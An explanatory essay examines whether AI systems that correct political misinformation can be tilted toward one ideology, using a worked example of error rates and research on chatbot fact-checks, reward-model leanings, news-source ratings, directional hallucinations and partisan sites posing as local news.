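# Can AI systems built to correct political misinformation be used to favour an ideology?

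## How AI systems correct political misinformation

Misinformation is false or misleading information, whether or not the person spreading it means to deceive. For years, the people who publicly corrected political misinformation were mostly journalists at specialist organisations, such as PolitiFact and Snopes in the United States and Full Fact in the United Kingdom. A professional may spend hours or days on one claim (Quelle and Bovet, 2023, *The Perils & Promises of Fact-checking with Large Language Models*), and far more claims circulate than any staff can examine. Fact-checkers, social media platforms and AI companies have therefore turned to corrective systems, AI systems that find, label, rebut or add context to false or biased information. Most of the recent systems run on a large language model (LLM), which learns from large amounts of text to produce text and also underlies today's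 chatbots.

AI systems that correct political misinformation judge issues that political parties dispute, so they might favour one party. A system has a political tilt if it systematically favours one side in a way that the evidence does not justify.

### The main kinds of corrective system

The most cautious systems only pick out claims for people to check. Full Fact's *How AI can help fact checkers* (2025) describes software that monitors newspapers, broadcasts, online video, social media and the record of the UK Parliament. The software splits the text into sentences, and an AI model labels each one by the type of claim it contains. Full Fact built the model by further training BERT, a Google language model, on examples the charity had labelled itself. This stage removes predictions, because nobody can verify them, and reduces hundreds of thousands of sentences to tens of thousands. Each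 claim also gets a score for "checkworthiness", the likelihood that it deserves a fact-checker's time. The charity never uses a model to judge whether a claim is true. Its staff investigate the claims and write the articles. More than 40 organisations in 30 countries use the tools every day, and in November 2025 the International Fact-Checking Network reported that Full Fact was offering them to American newsrooms ahead of the 2026 midterm elections.

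Some chatbots give verdicts directly to readers, with no journalist in between. Snopes's FactBot answers questions from the archive of articles written by Snopes staff. Cal Poly DxHub's *Snopes.com integrates a generative AI FactBot to improve user interactions* describes the Californian university's part in building it. People put the same questions to general chatbots, which have no such archive. These include Grok, which replies to users under posts on the social network X. About 10% of Americans get news from chatbots at least sometimes, according to Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026). Huo (2026), in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, found that popular chatbots mostly debunked false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia, while the AI summaries above search results did worse. In the same week, Full Fact (2026) reported that several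 models had repeated misinformation when its staff asked about fake content and false claims then circulating online. The two tests used different material, so their results don't necessarily conflict.

Other models rate news sources instead of claims. In *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings* (2023, updated 2025), Yang and Menczer gave nine LLMs the web addresses of 7,523 news sites and asked for a credibility score from 0 to 1, or −1 if the model had no knowledge of the site. GPT-4o gave Reuters 1.0. The models' rankings agreed more with each other (an average correlation of 0.79, where 1 means the same order) than with those of human experts (0.50). Some errors were mix-ups, as when five of the nine models took the site of the American Lyme Disease Foundation for that of the Animal Legal Defense Fund. Such ratings matter because an AI search engine has to rely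 on some sites more than others, even if it doesn't show a score.

Other models write the correction or argue for it. In 2026, the CheckThat! Lab, an annual competition for fact-checking software, added a task in which systems write whole fact-checking articles. Struß, Schellhammer and colleagues (2026) report in *The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab* that articles by LLMs are still much worse than those by experts, especially in building an argument from the evidence. AI systems also draft some of the Community Notes that X attaches to posts. *Can AI Debias the News?* (2026) tests a milder treatment, in which a model rewords slanted headlines from the liberal channel MSNBC and conservative readers rate how much they trust the results. As for argument, He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, cite Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), who found that an LLM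 could reduce people's belief in conspiracy theories.

### A claim about crime, step by step

Suppose that a candidate for mayor of Port Ellery, an invented city, posts that violent crime is up 30% since Mayor Hale took office. The police recorded 1,000 violent offences in the year before Hale arrived and 1,300 last year. Full Fact once used a similar claim, that crime is rising in London, as an example of what software could help to settle quickly. *Full Fact is developing two new tools for automated fact-checking*, an article on journalism.co.uk, describes this example and a program that fetches the official statistics. Even with such a program, somebody has to make a choice at every step between the post and the published correction.

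The first choice is whether to check the challenger's post or another claim, such as Hale's boast that burglary has fallen. Snopes checks whatever most readers are asking about, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. In a survey reported in *Spotting the harmful needles in the haystack*, seventy fact-checking organisations named other factors: the harm a claim could do, its reach, and the power of the person making it. If the challenger's post spread widely in Port Ellery, the Snopes rule would select it, while a rule that stresses power would give priority to checking Hale, who runs the city. Members of the International Fact-Checking Network promise not to concentrate unduly on one side, but they don't promise to check equal numbers of claims from each. Where a model scores the claims, the people who labelled its training examples have already made much of the choice about what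 to check.

An LLM-based system then usually splits the claim into parts, as in the pipeline described in *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (2026). It can test whether offences rose by 30% and whether they did so after Hale took office. The post also implies that Hale is to blame, and the designer has to decide whether the system should test implied claims.

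The next step is retrieval, in which the model searches for outside sources and uses them in its answer. Quelle and Bovet let GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write their own Google queries, read ten results at a time and search again if necessary, for at most three rounds. They warn that such systems tend to treat whatever they find as trustworthy. Someone must therefore choose whether the system may search the open web, official statistics, a list of approved outlets, or a single archive. This choice can matter more than the choice of model. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 LLMs on more than 6,000 claims that PolitiFact had already judged. Web search helped moderately. Giving the models summaries of PolitiFact's articles raised their macro F1, a score that weights each verdict category equally, by 233% on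 average. However, the summaries included PolitiFact's verdicts and the test counted agreement with PolitiFact as success, so the gain mostly measures how closely a model follows the archive it receives.

For Port Ellery, suppose the search returns the police figures, a survey of crime victims that finds no clear change, eight news stories, and a record of a change in police practice: two years ago officers began to count online threats as violent offences. The population has grown by a tenth, so offences per resident rose by about 18%, while homicides fell. All of this is accurate, but it doesn't settle which measure should stand for "violent crime". Nor does the number of sources, since the eight news stories may all repeat one police press release. Schlichtkrull, Ousidhoum and Vlachos (2023), in *The Intended Uses of Automated Fact-Checking Artefacts*, describe how readers can mistake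 a large number of documents for independent confirmation. They add that if a system presents one piece of evidence as the most relevant, people may accept that ranking when they would not have reached it themselves.

The system then gives a verdict, which depends on the labels its designer allows. PolitiFact uses six, from "True" down to "Pants on Fire". The chatbot that He and colleagues built had three: true, false and unverifiable. It could rate the Port Ellery claim true, because the recorded figures match, or unverifiable, because the measures disagree. PolitiFact's scale would also allow "Half True". DeVerna and colleagues added "Not Enough Information" so that a model could abstain. Someone also has to decide how much missing context makes a correct number misleading, and they can't determine that from the Port Ellery statistics.

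The last step is the wording. A correction might open with "Recorded violent crime has risen 30% under Mayor Hale" and mention the new counting rule further down. It could instead open with the counting rule and the survey, and give the 30% figure at the end. Both versions state the same facts but leave different impressions. Some systems write the article to fit a verdict they already have. *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026* (2026) describes one such system, an entry in the article-writing competition that gives an LLM the fact-checker's verdict in advance. The competition encourages this by supplying the verdict along with the claim and the evidence. Struß and colleagues define its main score as a combination of support in the expert's article, correct citations and the share of the evidence that the text cites. Two articles with opposite emphasis could both score well on this measure.

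### How a language model gets its behaviour

When an LLM corrects misinformation, nobody writes down most of these choices as rules. They depend on how the model tends to behave, which is shaped by several layers of work.

A developer first trains the model to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a very large body of text that the developer selects. Quelle and Bovet explain that for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 this text included Common Crawl, an archive of web pages that goes back to 2008. This training alone teaches the model grammar, many facts, and the usual ways people write about topics such as crime and mayors.

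Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on chosen examples, such as questions paired with good answers. If many of the examples are cautious about crime statistics, the model's later answers will tend to be cautious about them too.

Developers often train an LLM further on human judgements. People compare answers to the same question and mark the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict those judgements so that it can score new answers without a person. The developer then adjusts the LLM over many rounds so that its answers score higher. If the raters tend to prefer answers that mention victim surveys, the reward model will score such answers higher and the LLM will mention victim surveys more often, even though nobody wrote a rule about them.

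The system prompt requires no training. It is a set of standing instructions that an operator, often a different company from the developer, gives the model before the user's first message. Users often never see it. Yang and Menczer used a one-sentence system prompt for their ratings: "You are an assistant to determine the credibility of websites." In a further test, they added a second sentence to tell the model that it identified as a Democrat, an Independent or a Republican.

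Operators can also limit which sources the system retrieves. He and colleagues made a left-leaning and a right-leaning fact-checker from the same model, GPT 5.1, using only the system prompt and the list of permitted news sites.

### The argument that corrective systems can favour a side

Researchers on automated fact-checking have noticed that it could be used to favour one side, but they don't always say who could do this. Schlichtkrull and colleagues searched 100 highly cited papers for statements about who would own the proposed systems and decide on their use. The papers mentioned owners in about 10% of the clearly described uses and 3% of the vague ones. Yajima, Oka and Okubo (2026) explicitly include malicious judgements that favour particular people or organisations among the risks they analyse in *Taxonomy of Risks on Automated Fact-Checking Systems Considering its Propagation*.

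The general argument has five premises. Its conclusion is about what someone could do with a corrective system, so it could be true even if every system now in use were fair.

1. Correction requires choices that evidence alone does not settle. In Port Ellery every figure was accurate, and the figures still did not dictate a measure, a label or an opening sentence.
2. Whoever controls the system can make those choices serve a side. An operator who supports Hale could have the system prefer the victim survey when police figures embarrass the mayor, and the police figures when they flatter her.
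3. People change their minds in response, even when the system is wrong. If readers ignored it, or followed it only when it was right, a tilt would have little political effect.
4. Users and auditors often cannot see the tilt. A reader gets one answer to one question, and rarely learns how the system would have treated the same claim from the other party. He and colleagues liken the user to someone who hires an agent without knowing the agent's training, competence or biases.
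5. Existing safeguards do not remove it. This premise answers the objection that audits, published instructions or review by people of opposing views would catch a partisan system before it did much harm.

If all five are true, then an owner, a government or an outsider who gains control can use a corrective system to favour an ideology.

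## Telling a tilt apart from an accurate but uneven result

Critics of a corrective system usually complain that it flags one party more often than the other. That can happen for good or bad reasons, so anyone testing the five premises needs a better way to recognise a tilt. Knowing which fault a critic means also helps, because people use "bias" for at least four different faults.

### Four things that people call bias

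A system makes one-sided mistakes if it wrongly rejects more of one party's true claims, or lets more of the other party's false claims pass. In Port Ellery, such a system might reject one in ten of the challenger's accurate posts and only one in twenty of Mayor Hale's. Issues & Insights (2026), an American opinion site, accused most chatbots of this fault after publishing a test of 100 questions. One question asked what share of households with children have a child who goes hungry from poverty on an average day, and every model answered correctly (less than 1%). Over the whole test, every model except Grok gave more of the left's falsehoods than of the right's. This result depends heavily on who wrote the questions. If the left's falsehoods in the test were easier to mistake for the truth than the right's, a fair model would also give more of the left's.

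A system can also give the right verdict every time and still choose unevenly what to check. If it examines all of the challenger's claims about crime and a fifth of Hale's, voters will hear about many more of the challenger's errors. Wack and Warren (2026) compared several kinds of checker in *Fact-check?* and found that selection has a large effect on published verdicts. Grok, which answers whatever X users ask about, judged 51.4% of posts true when it gave a true or false verdict. Across 39 professional organisations, the share of true verdicts was 8%. Professionals mostly look for claims that seem false, so the share of a politician's checked claims that failed doesn't show how honest the politician is.

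A system can favour one side in its wording even when it selects and rates claims fairly. Suppose Hale and the challenger each overstate a figure by a tenth, and the system rates both claims false. If it then writes that Hale "rounded up" and that the challenger "misled voters", readers will form different opinions of two people who did the same thing.

The last fault is a lean on a question of value, which evidence can't settle. *@GROKSET* (Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues, 2026) collects more than 180,000 public conversations with Grok. In one, a user asked which of three Nigerian presidential candidates Grok would choose on competence, capacity and credibility, and Grok gave Peter Obi "a narrow edge". Facts bear on that question, but a voter still has to decide how much each quality counts. Researchers often look for such leans with political quizzes, and Brookings' *Is the politicization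 of generative AI inevitable?* describes giving them to seven chatbots. Error rates can't measure this kind of bias because there is no correct answer to compare with the model's, so it needs its own definition of neutrality.

### A worked example

Suppose parties A and B each post 1,000 factual claims, and 10% of A's claims and 20% of B's are false. A checker applies the same standard to both parties. It catches 90% of false claims, and its false alarm rate, the share of true claims it wrongly marks as false, is 5%.

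| | False claims caught | True claims wrongly flagged | Total flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party A | 90 of 100 | 45 of 900 | 135 |
| Party B | 180 of 200 | 40 of 800 | 220 |
| Party B, with a false alarm rate of 10% | 180 of 200 | 80 of 800 | 260 |

B receives 63% more flags than A only because it posted more falsehoods. The checker has treated the parties alike, though B's supporters will probably call it biased. If the false alarm rate rises to 10% for B but stays at 5% for A, B's total rises to 260. Those 40 extra flags are a tilt, since they all fall on true posts that the checker would have passed under the standard it uses for A.

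Someone who sees only the totals of 135 and 220 flags can't tell whether the checker is tilted against B. If B had made 100 false claims, the same number as A, a false alarm rate of about 14% on B's true posts would also produce 220 flags. Equal totals wouldn't prove fairness either. To flag only 135 of B's posts at the original false alarm rate, the checker would have to miss 105 of B's 200 false claims, which would be a tilt in B's favour.

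Reviewing the flagged posts doesn't reveal the tilt. When the checker is fair, 33% of the flags on A's posts are mistakes (45 of 135), compared with 18% for B (40 of 220). After B's false alarm rate doubles, 31% of the flags on B's posts are mistakes (80 of 260), still slightly below A's share. An auditor who looked only at flags would conclude that the checker was a little harder on A. To find the tilt, the auditor also has to examine posts the checker didn't flag and work out what share of each party's true posts it flagged.

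Now suppose the checker has time for only some of the posts, and picks 400 of A's and 800 of B's at random. If its accuracy is unchanged, it flags 54 of A's and 176 of B's. B had 1.6 times as many flags as A before and now has 3.3 times as many, although every verdict follows the same standard. Whether this is a tilt depends on why the checker examines more of B's posts. If B's posts reach twice as many people, a rule based on reach could justify the extra checking. If the operator dislikes B, it is a tilt, even though no individual verdict shows it. Dividing the flags by the number of posts checked gives the old rates, 13.5% and 22%, but only because the posts were chosen at random. If the checker had searched for B's most suspicious posts, a higher share of the ones it checked would have been false.

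Totals reveal even less about wording or values, because a count of flags leaves out what the corrections said.

### What Grok's and Perplexity's verdicts show

In 2025, X users could ask for a fact-check from Grok or from a bot run by Perplexity, an AI search company. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, gathered all the English-language fact-check requests made to the two bots from February to September that year. The 1,671,841 requests made up 7.6% of all interactions with the bots, and most were about politics, economics and current events.

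People who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the reverse was true of Perplexity. In posts announcing the results, Rand said Republicans were 59% more likely to use Grok and Democrats were 16% more likely to use Perplexity.

Both bots nevertheless rated posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate more often. This counts against the view that Grok simply takes the side of its users, or of Elon Musk, whose company xAI built it, but it doesn't show that either bot treats the parties alike. Republicans may have posted more falsehoods, or both bots may be tilted against them, perhaps because their developers trained them on similar text. Grok could even be too lenient towards Republicans and still produce this result. In the worked example, a checker that missed 40 more of B's false claims would still flag 180 of B's posts, compared with 135 of A's.

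Users also decided which posts the bots would check. Both Democrats and Republicans were more likely to ask about posts by Republicans, who were about twice as likely to be the target of a request, according to Rand. The raw number of "false" verdicts on Republican posts therefore depends on which posts users asked about as well as what the bots concluded. This resembles the variant where the checker examined more of B's posts, except that here the extra attention came from users, not an operator.

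The two bots agreed on 52.6% of the posts they both rated. On 13.6%, one rated the claim true and the other rated it false. At least one bot was wrong in each of these cases unless the post was ambiguous, so mistakes can't be rare. These figures don't show which bot was wrong or which party the mistakes hurt. Agreement is also only weak evidence that a rating is correct, because two models can make the same mistake.

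Renault and colleagues then compared the bots with human fact-checkers on a sample of 100 posts. Grok agreed with the fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%, while the fact-checkers agreed with each other 64.0% of the time. The versions of Grok available through xAI's API did better, and their agreement with the fact-checkers did not differ significantly from the fact-checkers' agreement with each other. According to Wack and Warren, the September 2026 version of the study covers 1,555,275 requests to Grok and Perplexity and has human ratings for 188 posts, up from 100. On those 188 posts, Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, and the fact-checkers agreed with each other 59.3% of the time.

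That is good evidence that the bot agreed with professionals nearly as consistently as they agreed with one another. It is little evidence about tilt, because the disagreements behind an average could be spread evenly or could mostly involve true posts by one party. The sample is also too small to settle whether the bot tilts. If the 188 posts were divided equally between the parties, chance alone could produce a gap of roughly 14 percentage points between the two agreement rates, whereas the tilt in the worked example was a difference of only 5 points in the false alarm rate. xAI also changed Grok's instructions during the period, so the averages may combine versions that behaved differently.

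The study ended with a preregistered survey experiment on 1,592 people in the United States. Reading an LLM's fact-check made participants' beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks do in other studies. Republicans and Democrats responded differently when they knew that Grok had written the fact-check, but naming Perplexity didn't have this effect. The experiment therefore supports the premise that corrective systems change people's minds, at least when people read the answers. On X, however, Grok's replies typically reached only small audiences, according to *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026), which examined 169,137 exchanges.

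### The dispute over human fact-checkers as the yardstick

Calculating a false alarm rate requires deciding which claims are true, and researchers usually leave that to professional fact-checkers. Renault and colleagues hired some for their comparison, and DeVerna and colleagues used PolitiFact's verdicts. Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, have defended dropping professional fact-checkers from their platforms by claiming that the fact-checkers are biased against Republicans. If they are, a test that treats their verdicts as the truth can't detect the same bias in a model.

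Suppose that, in the worked example, the professionals wrongly reject 10% of B's true claims and an AI system copies their verdicts exactly. The system will get a perfect agreement score while labelling 80 of B's true posts as false. A system that treated the parties alike would score worse and would seem to be letting B's falsehoods through. Hiring more fact-checkers would reduce random disagreement between them, but it wouldn't remove a tilt that most of them share.

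One reply is to put the same questions to a politically balanced group of laypeople. Mosleh, Yang and colleagues did this in a 2024 *Nature* study of human behaviour on Twitter, rather than of AI. MIT Sloan's *Social media users’ actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences* (2024) summarises it. The researchers took 9,000 users who had shared election hashtags in October 2020, half supporting Donald Trump and half supporting Joe Biden. By the following July, Twitter had suspended 19.6% of the Trump group and 4.5% of the Biden group.

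To find out whether the two groups had behaved differently, the researchers had eight professional fact-checkers and politically balanced groups of laypeople rate the trustworthiness of 60 news sites. By either set of ratings, the Trump group had shared four times as many links to low-quality sites. The researchers also found similar associations between conservatism and low-quality news in seven other datasets, which included data from 16 countries. A neutral rule against misinformation would therefore have suspended more of the Trump group, just as the fair checker flagged more of B's posts. The study doesn't rule out that Twitter was biased as well, and Rand, a co-author, cautioned that these users don't represent Americans in general.

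Rating whole sites is crude because unreliable outlets also publish true stories. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, looked at individual posts by using Community Notes, which become visible only if users who tend to disagree with each other rate them helpful. Of the notes volunteers proposed, 60% were on posts by Republicans. Of the 19,569 notes that were approved, 70% were on posts by Republicans, 2.3 times as many as on posts by Democrats. If left-leaning volunteers had caused the imbalance, the need for approval from both sides should have reduced it, but it grew. The number of posts from each party doesn't explain the imbalance either, because a random sample of 474,394 posts contained more by Democrats.

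This is fairly strong evidence that the difference doesn't come only from the politics of professional fact-checkers. The size of the difference is less certain. When the researchers used two simpler methods to identify users' parties, the ratio fell to 1.7 with one and 2.1 with the other. Their random sample covered posts of every kind, so it can't show how many checkable claims each party made. Volunteers also choose what to write about, and few posts get a visible note. Wack and Warren studied 29,294 posts that someone had asked Grok to check, and only 3.3% had one.

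A balanced crowd can also be wrong, for instance when both parties believe the same myth. But it provides a standard that neither party controls, and people seem to value that. Glauser (2026), in *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?*, describes research by Martel and colleagues in which Democrats and Republicans both preferred experts to ordinary people as judges. However, they could trust a large lay jury as much as experts, or more, if it had equal numbers from each party and its members had consulted each other.

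Neither the Twitter study nor the Community Notes study measured an AI system's errors. They make it likely that a fair system would have flagged more Republican posts in the periods studied, but a real system could also have a tilt. Glauser reports that Grok and Perplexity rated as true between 21% and 28% of the posts that Community Notes had called misleading. To find out whether such disagreements favour a party, researchers could ask a balanced panel to judge random samples of each party's posts, including posts the system had not flagged, and compare the system's error rates for the two parties.

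## How a slant enters without the builder intending it

Comparing error rates for two parties can reveal a tilt but not its source. The builder may not have intended or even noticed it. According to the first premise, correction requires choices that evidence alone does not settle. Builders make many of these choices indirectly, by picking training examples for some other purpose, using a model to choose which news sites to trust, or having it answer questions from articles without checking what it adds.

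### Training a model to prefer true statements

A reward model learns to score answers by training on pairs in which people have marked the better one. In the usual method, if the gap between the two scores is d, the model gives the higher-scoring answer a probability of 1/(1 + e^−d) of being the better one, which is 50% for a gap of zero, 73% for a gap of one and 88% for a gap of two. Training adjusts the model to give high probabilities to the answers that people marked. The marks show which answer people preferred but not why, so the model may pick up any feature that the preferred answers share, such as length or a formal tone. It then uses what it has learned to score texts on other subjects.

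Earlier research found that LLMs leaned further left after fine-tuning. Developers usually fine-tune for helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness together, so it was unclear which aim was responsible. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) isolated truthfulness by training reward models only on true and false statements. They used four datasets: facts from Wikipedia, science questions, questions designed to draw false answers from LLMs, and 4,000 obvious facts and falsehoods written by GPT-4 and Gemini. They trained three sizes of Pythia, an open model, on each dataset.

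The researchers then had these models score 13,855 pairs of political statements. Each pair had a left-leaning and a right-leaning statement on the same topic, such as a call for more business regulation to protect consumers and a call for less to help growth. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the left-leaning statements scored higher on average, and larger models usually leaned further left. Three existing reward models, which other developers had trained on ordinary human preferences, also leaned left.

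Openly political examples in the training data are unlikely to explain the slant. Fulay and colleagues searched for political content with keywords and GPT-3.5, found it in about 2% of one dataset and less than 1% of the others, and removed it before training. However, Pythia had already learned from a very large body of text before this training. If the publications that state scientific facts carefully also tend to print left-leaning opinions, the model could have learned to associate the two.

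Writing style could also produce a lean. If false statements and right-leaning statements both used "not" more often, for example, a reward model could learn to give lower scores to statements containing it. The researchers tested this with a simpler model that only counts sequences of up to three words. It reproduced the lean for the facts written by GPT-4 and Gemini, but not for the other three datasets, so style probably explains only a small part of the result.

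A third possibility is that left-leaning positions agree with established facts more often. A model that had learned the facts would then score those positions higher, and the evidence would justify the difference, so it wouldn't be a slant. The results by topic only partly support this. The models trained on truth did prefer left-leaning statements about climate change, where science bears directly on the dispute. But they leaned further left on labour unions, where facts settle much less, and they preferred right-leaning statements on taxes and the death penalty. Many of the statements also describe what a government should do, so they can't be true or false in the way an answer to a science question can.

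*On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) goes further and treats a left lean as unavoidable in models trained to follow human values. The reversals on taxes and the death penalty count against a strong version of that view. The link with size is probably not limited to Pythia, since Exler and colleagues (2025), cited in *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning* (2026), found that models with more parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, agreed more with left-leaning parties. But such studies mostly ask models for opinions, so they can't separate a lean in values from a better grasp of the facts.

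Fulay and colleagues' result bears more directly on how corrections are worded than on whether their verdicts are right. They didn't test a fact-checker, and a high score for a left-leaning opinion is not a wrong verdict. Suppose a developer uses a reward model to train the Port Ellery system, and the system can write two equally accurate corrections, one mentioning that Mayor Hale cut youth services and the other that Hale cut police patrols. A reward model with a left lean might regularly score the first one higher, even if its training examples were all about chemistry and geography. The developer would then have influenced the political emphasis of the corrections without making a decision about politics.

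### Letting a model rate the news

Yang and Menczer asked nine LLMs to rate news sites and gave them only the web addresses, so the ratings depended on what the models had learned in training. To look for political bias, they used 2,683 sites that other researchers had scored from −1 (shared only by Democrats) to +1 (shared only by Republicans) by matching more than half a million Twitter accounts with US voter records. They found a liberal bias in the ratings of all nine models.

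When Yang and Menczer then added the sentence that assigned the models a party, Republican or Democratic, the models favoured the sites that the party's supporters share. An operator is unlikely to add such a sentence by accident. But users often reveal their politics to a chatbot, and Yang and Menczer didn't test whether this also changes the ratings.

Even a small bias in a rating can have a large effect on an answer. Suppose two newspapers in Port Ellery are equally accurate, but a model rates the liberal one 0.72 and the conservative one 0.68. If the operator limits the system to sites rated at least 0.7, it will never retrieve anything from the conservative paper. A second model might not catch the mistake, because the models agreed with each other much more than with human experts.

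The human ratings may also be biased. Yang and Menczer measured models' accuracy against a list that combines six others. Two of the six come from NewsGuard, a company that sells ratings of news sources, and Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that rates outlets for politics and accuracy. The six lists largely agree, but the people who make them could share political blind spots. As with professional fact-checkers, a model would then look accurate if it copied those blind spots and biased if it avoided them.

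A model may also have read the lists during training. In *Profiling News Media for Factuality and Bias Using LLMs*, Mujahid, Azizov and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 about each outlet's position in 16 policy areas, using Media Bias/Fact Check's definitions of left and right. They then trained software to turn the replies into a political label, and counted a label as correct if it matched Media Bias/Fact Check's own. The test therefore measures how well the software reproduces the website's judgements, whether or not those judgements are right. In a simpler test, they gave Llama 3 70B only the name of each outlet, and it matched the website's label of left, centre or right 87% of the time. The model may have known the outlets well or remembered the labels.

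In *News Credibility Assessment by LLMs and Humans*, Wenzel Neves, Jakob and Schmitt (2026) looked for signs of remembered ratings in the short explanations that three models gave with their own ratings. One model, GPT-OSS 120B, named a rating source in 1.8% of its explanations. Remembered ratings could have had more influence than this figure suggests, since a model can repeat a rating without naming its source.

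They also compared the models with members of the public, using surveys that reported each political group's answers separately. The models agreed closely with Media Bias/Fact Check and less closely with the public. For 27 American outlets, all three models came closest to the views of people on the centre-left, but the pattern for 20 German outlets was more mixed. This comparison doesn't depend on the experts' list, but it shows only whose opinions the ratings resemble. People on the centre-left might be better at recognising accurate outlets, and then the resemblance would not be a fault. Ratings from a politically balanced panel, like the one in the Twitter study, would be a better standard.

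### Invented sentences in answers about the news

A slant can enter even after a system has chosen a suitable source. LLMs sometimes add statements that the source doesn't support, called hallucinations. If these errors were random, they would make answers less reliable without favouring either side. *Directional Hallucinations* (Wang, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) tested whether hallucinations move an answer away from the politics of its source.

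The researchers took 21,727 American political news articles from 2012 to 2022, which experts had labelled left, centre or right. Llama 3 wrote one neutral question about each article, and four models answered it using only the article. A program compared every sentence of every answer with the article, and a sentence counted as a hallucination if the article contradicted it or didn't support it. A second model, which the researchers had trained on left-leaning and right-leaning articles, labelled each hallucinated sentence left or right. They measured drift by comparing the share of these sentences labelled left with the 50% expected if the errors favoured neither side. They left out articles from the centre at this last stage.

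| Model | Sentences the article did not support | Of these, labelled left | Labelled left when the article leaned right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepseek 7B | 21.3% | 69.8% | 65.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 14.2% | 67.0% | 62.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 14.1% | 64.2% | 60.3% |
| GPT-4o-Mini | 7.8% | 66.9% | 61.9% |

Across the four models, 67.5% of the hallucinated sentences were labelled left. The last column, which covers right-leaning articles, matters more because an answer based on a left-leaning article might be expected to sound left-leaning. In 1,000 sentences based on right-leaning articles, GPT-4o-Mini would produce about 78 hallucinations, 48 labelled left and 30 labelled right. Contested subjects such as presidential elections, immigration and gun control were among those with the most hallucinations.

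Wang and colleagues also found that the three open models spread their probability over more possible next tokens when they hallucinated, as one would expect if they were guessing. With Deepseek and Llama, the more uncertain a hallucinated sentence was, the more likely it was to have a left label. Mistral showed no such link. Some models may therefore fall back on associations from their training when the article doesn't supply an answer, though the experiment can't show which training data produced those associations.

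The weak point is the classifier that assigned the political labels. It had to choose left or right even if a sentence contained nothing political, such as an invented date. Wang and colleagues checked it on a balanced set of articles, where it labelled 53.4% left and was correct 74% of the time. They argue that this slight preference can't account for shares of 64% to 70%. But they checked it on whole articles, and it may treat single sentences written by an LLM differently. The published shares imply that about 70% of the hallucinations from left-leaning articles received a left label, compared with 63% from right-leaning articles. Such a small gap could mean that the LLMs drift left whatever they read, or that the classifier tends to label short, neutral sentences left.

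Labelling the sentences that the articles did support would help decide between these explanations. If 63% of the supported sentences from right-leaning articles also received a left label, the apparent drift would come mostly from the classifier. Without that comparison, the experiment is only suggestive evidence of a slant. The models are also small and much weaker than the best current systems, so the rates in the table may not apply to those systems.

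### Partisan sites that look like local news

An outsider can also exploit a system's choice of sources. Someone who wants to influence a chatbot that searches the web can publish pages that look like ordinary reporting and that the search is likely to find. They don't need access to the model or its instructions.

In September 2026, NewsGuard analysts published a test of seven chatbots in *Politico*. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports that the analysts used election prompts involving twelve partisan sites that resemble local news, six on the left and six on the right. Of the 168 answers, 48.2% cited at least one such site, and only one identified a site as partisan. In 7.7% of the answers, a partisan site was the only source named in the text. ChatGPT cited these sites most often, in 70.8% of its answers, and Grok least often, in 29.2%.

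NewsGuard has a commercial interest in this result, since it sells a browser extension that shows its ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini. The prompts involved the twelve sites, so the main figure of 48.2% doesn't estimate how often a typical question about an election leads to a partisan source. There were only 24 answers per chatbot on average, so small differences between products could be due to chance.

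NPR, the American public broadcaster, found a similar problem in October when it asked ChatGPT which House candidates in a Michigan district cared about affordability (Huo, 2026, *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates*). The chatbot put the Democrat Sean McCann first, said he had the most detailed published plan, and cited a site called the Kalamazoo Beacon. All 16 of the Beacon's stories were about McCann. The site belongs to a group of 37 that promote mostly Democrats, and NPR couldn't discover who runs them. ChatGPT cited sites from the group in 19 responses, about half of those in NPR's test, according to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026). Google's products avoided promoting them, so a search-based system doesn't have to promote such sites.

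The Michigan answer could pass a sentence-by-sentence fact-check and still favour McCann. If his supporters publish sixteen detailed articles about him and nobody does the same for his opponent, a chatbot that looks for detail will tend to put him first.

Republicans use the same method. One Nation, a group aligned with the party, runs at least six such sites in states with important Senate races, according to Popular Information's *Senate Republicans launch network of fake news sites*. The web address of one, the Alaska Navigator, was registered in March 2026, but the site carried an article dated January, which made it look more established. In NewsGuard's test, however, left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of the answers and right-leaning sites in 11.9%. NewsGuard noted that the progressive networks had published far more often in that period, so the chatbots may have treated the two sides'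 pages alike, and Republicans could gain the advantage by publishing more. Readers would still unknowingly receive more material from one party, for a reason unrelated to the evidence.

Foreign governments have tried to reach chatbots in the same way. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reported NewsGuard's finding that a Moscow-based network called Pravda was filling the web with false stories to influence AI answers. But in NPR and NewsGuard's test of foreign propaganda, which Huo reported in August 2026, six chatbots debunked the false stories about three-quarters of the time. The testers wrote two questions about each of 15 stories, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true. To count as a debunking, an answer had to challenge the story at the start, analyse it accurately and reach the right conclusion. Ordinary search results left the stories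 unchallenged more often than the chatbots did.

The two NewsGuard tests measured different things. In the summer test, a chatbot could cite a Russian site and still succeed if it explained that the site's story was false. In September, NewsGuard counted citations of partisan sites, whether or not the answers were accurate. NewsGuard had also already fact-checked each foreign story in the summer test, so a chatbot with web access might find a direct rebuttal, whereas a partisan page about a candidate's housing plan may contain no false claim to rebut.

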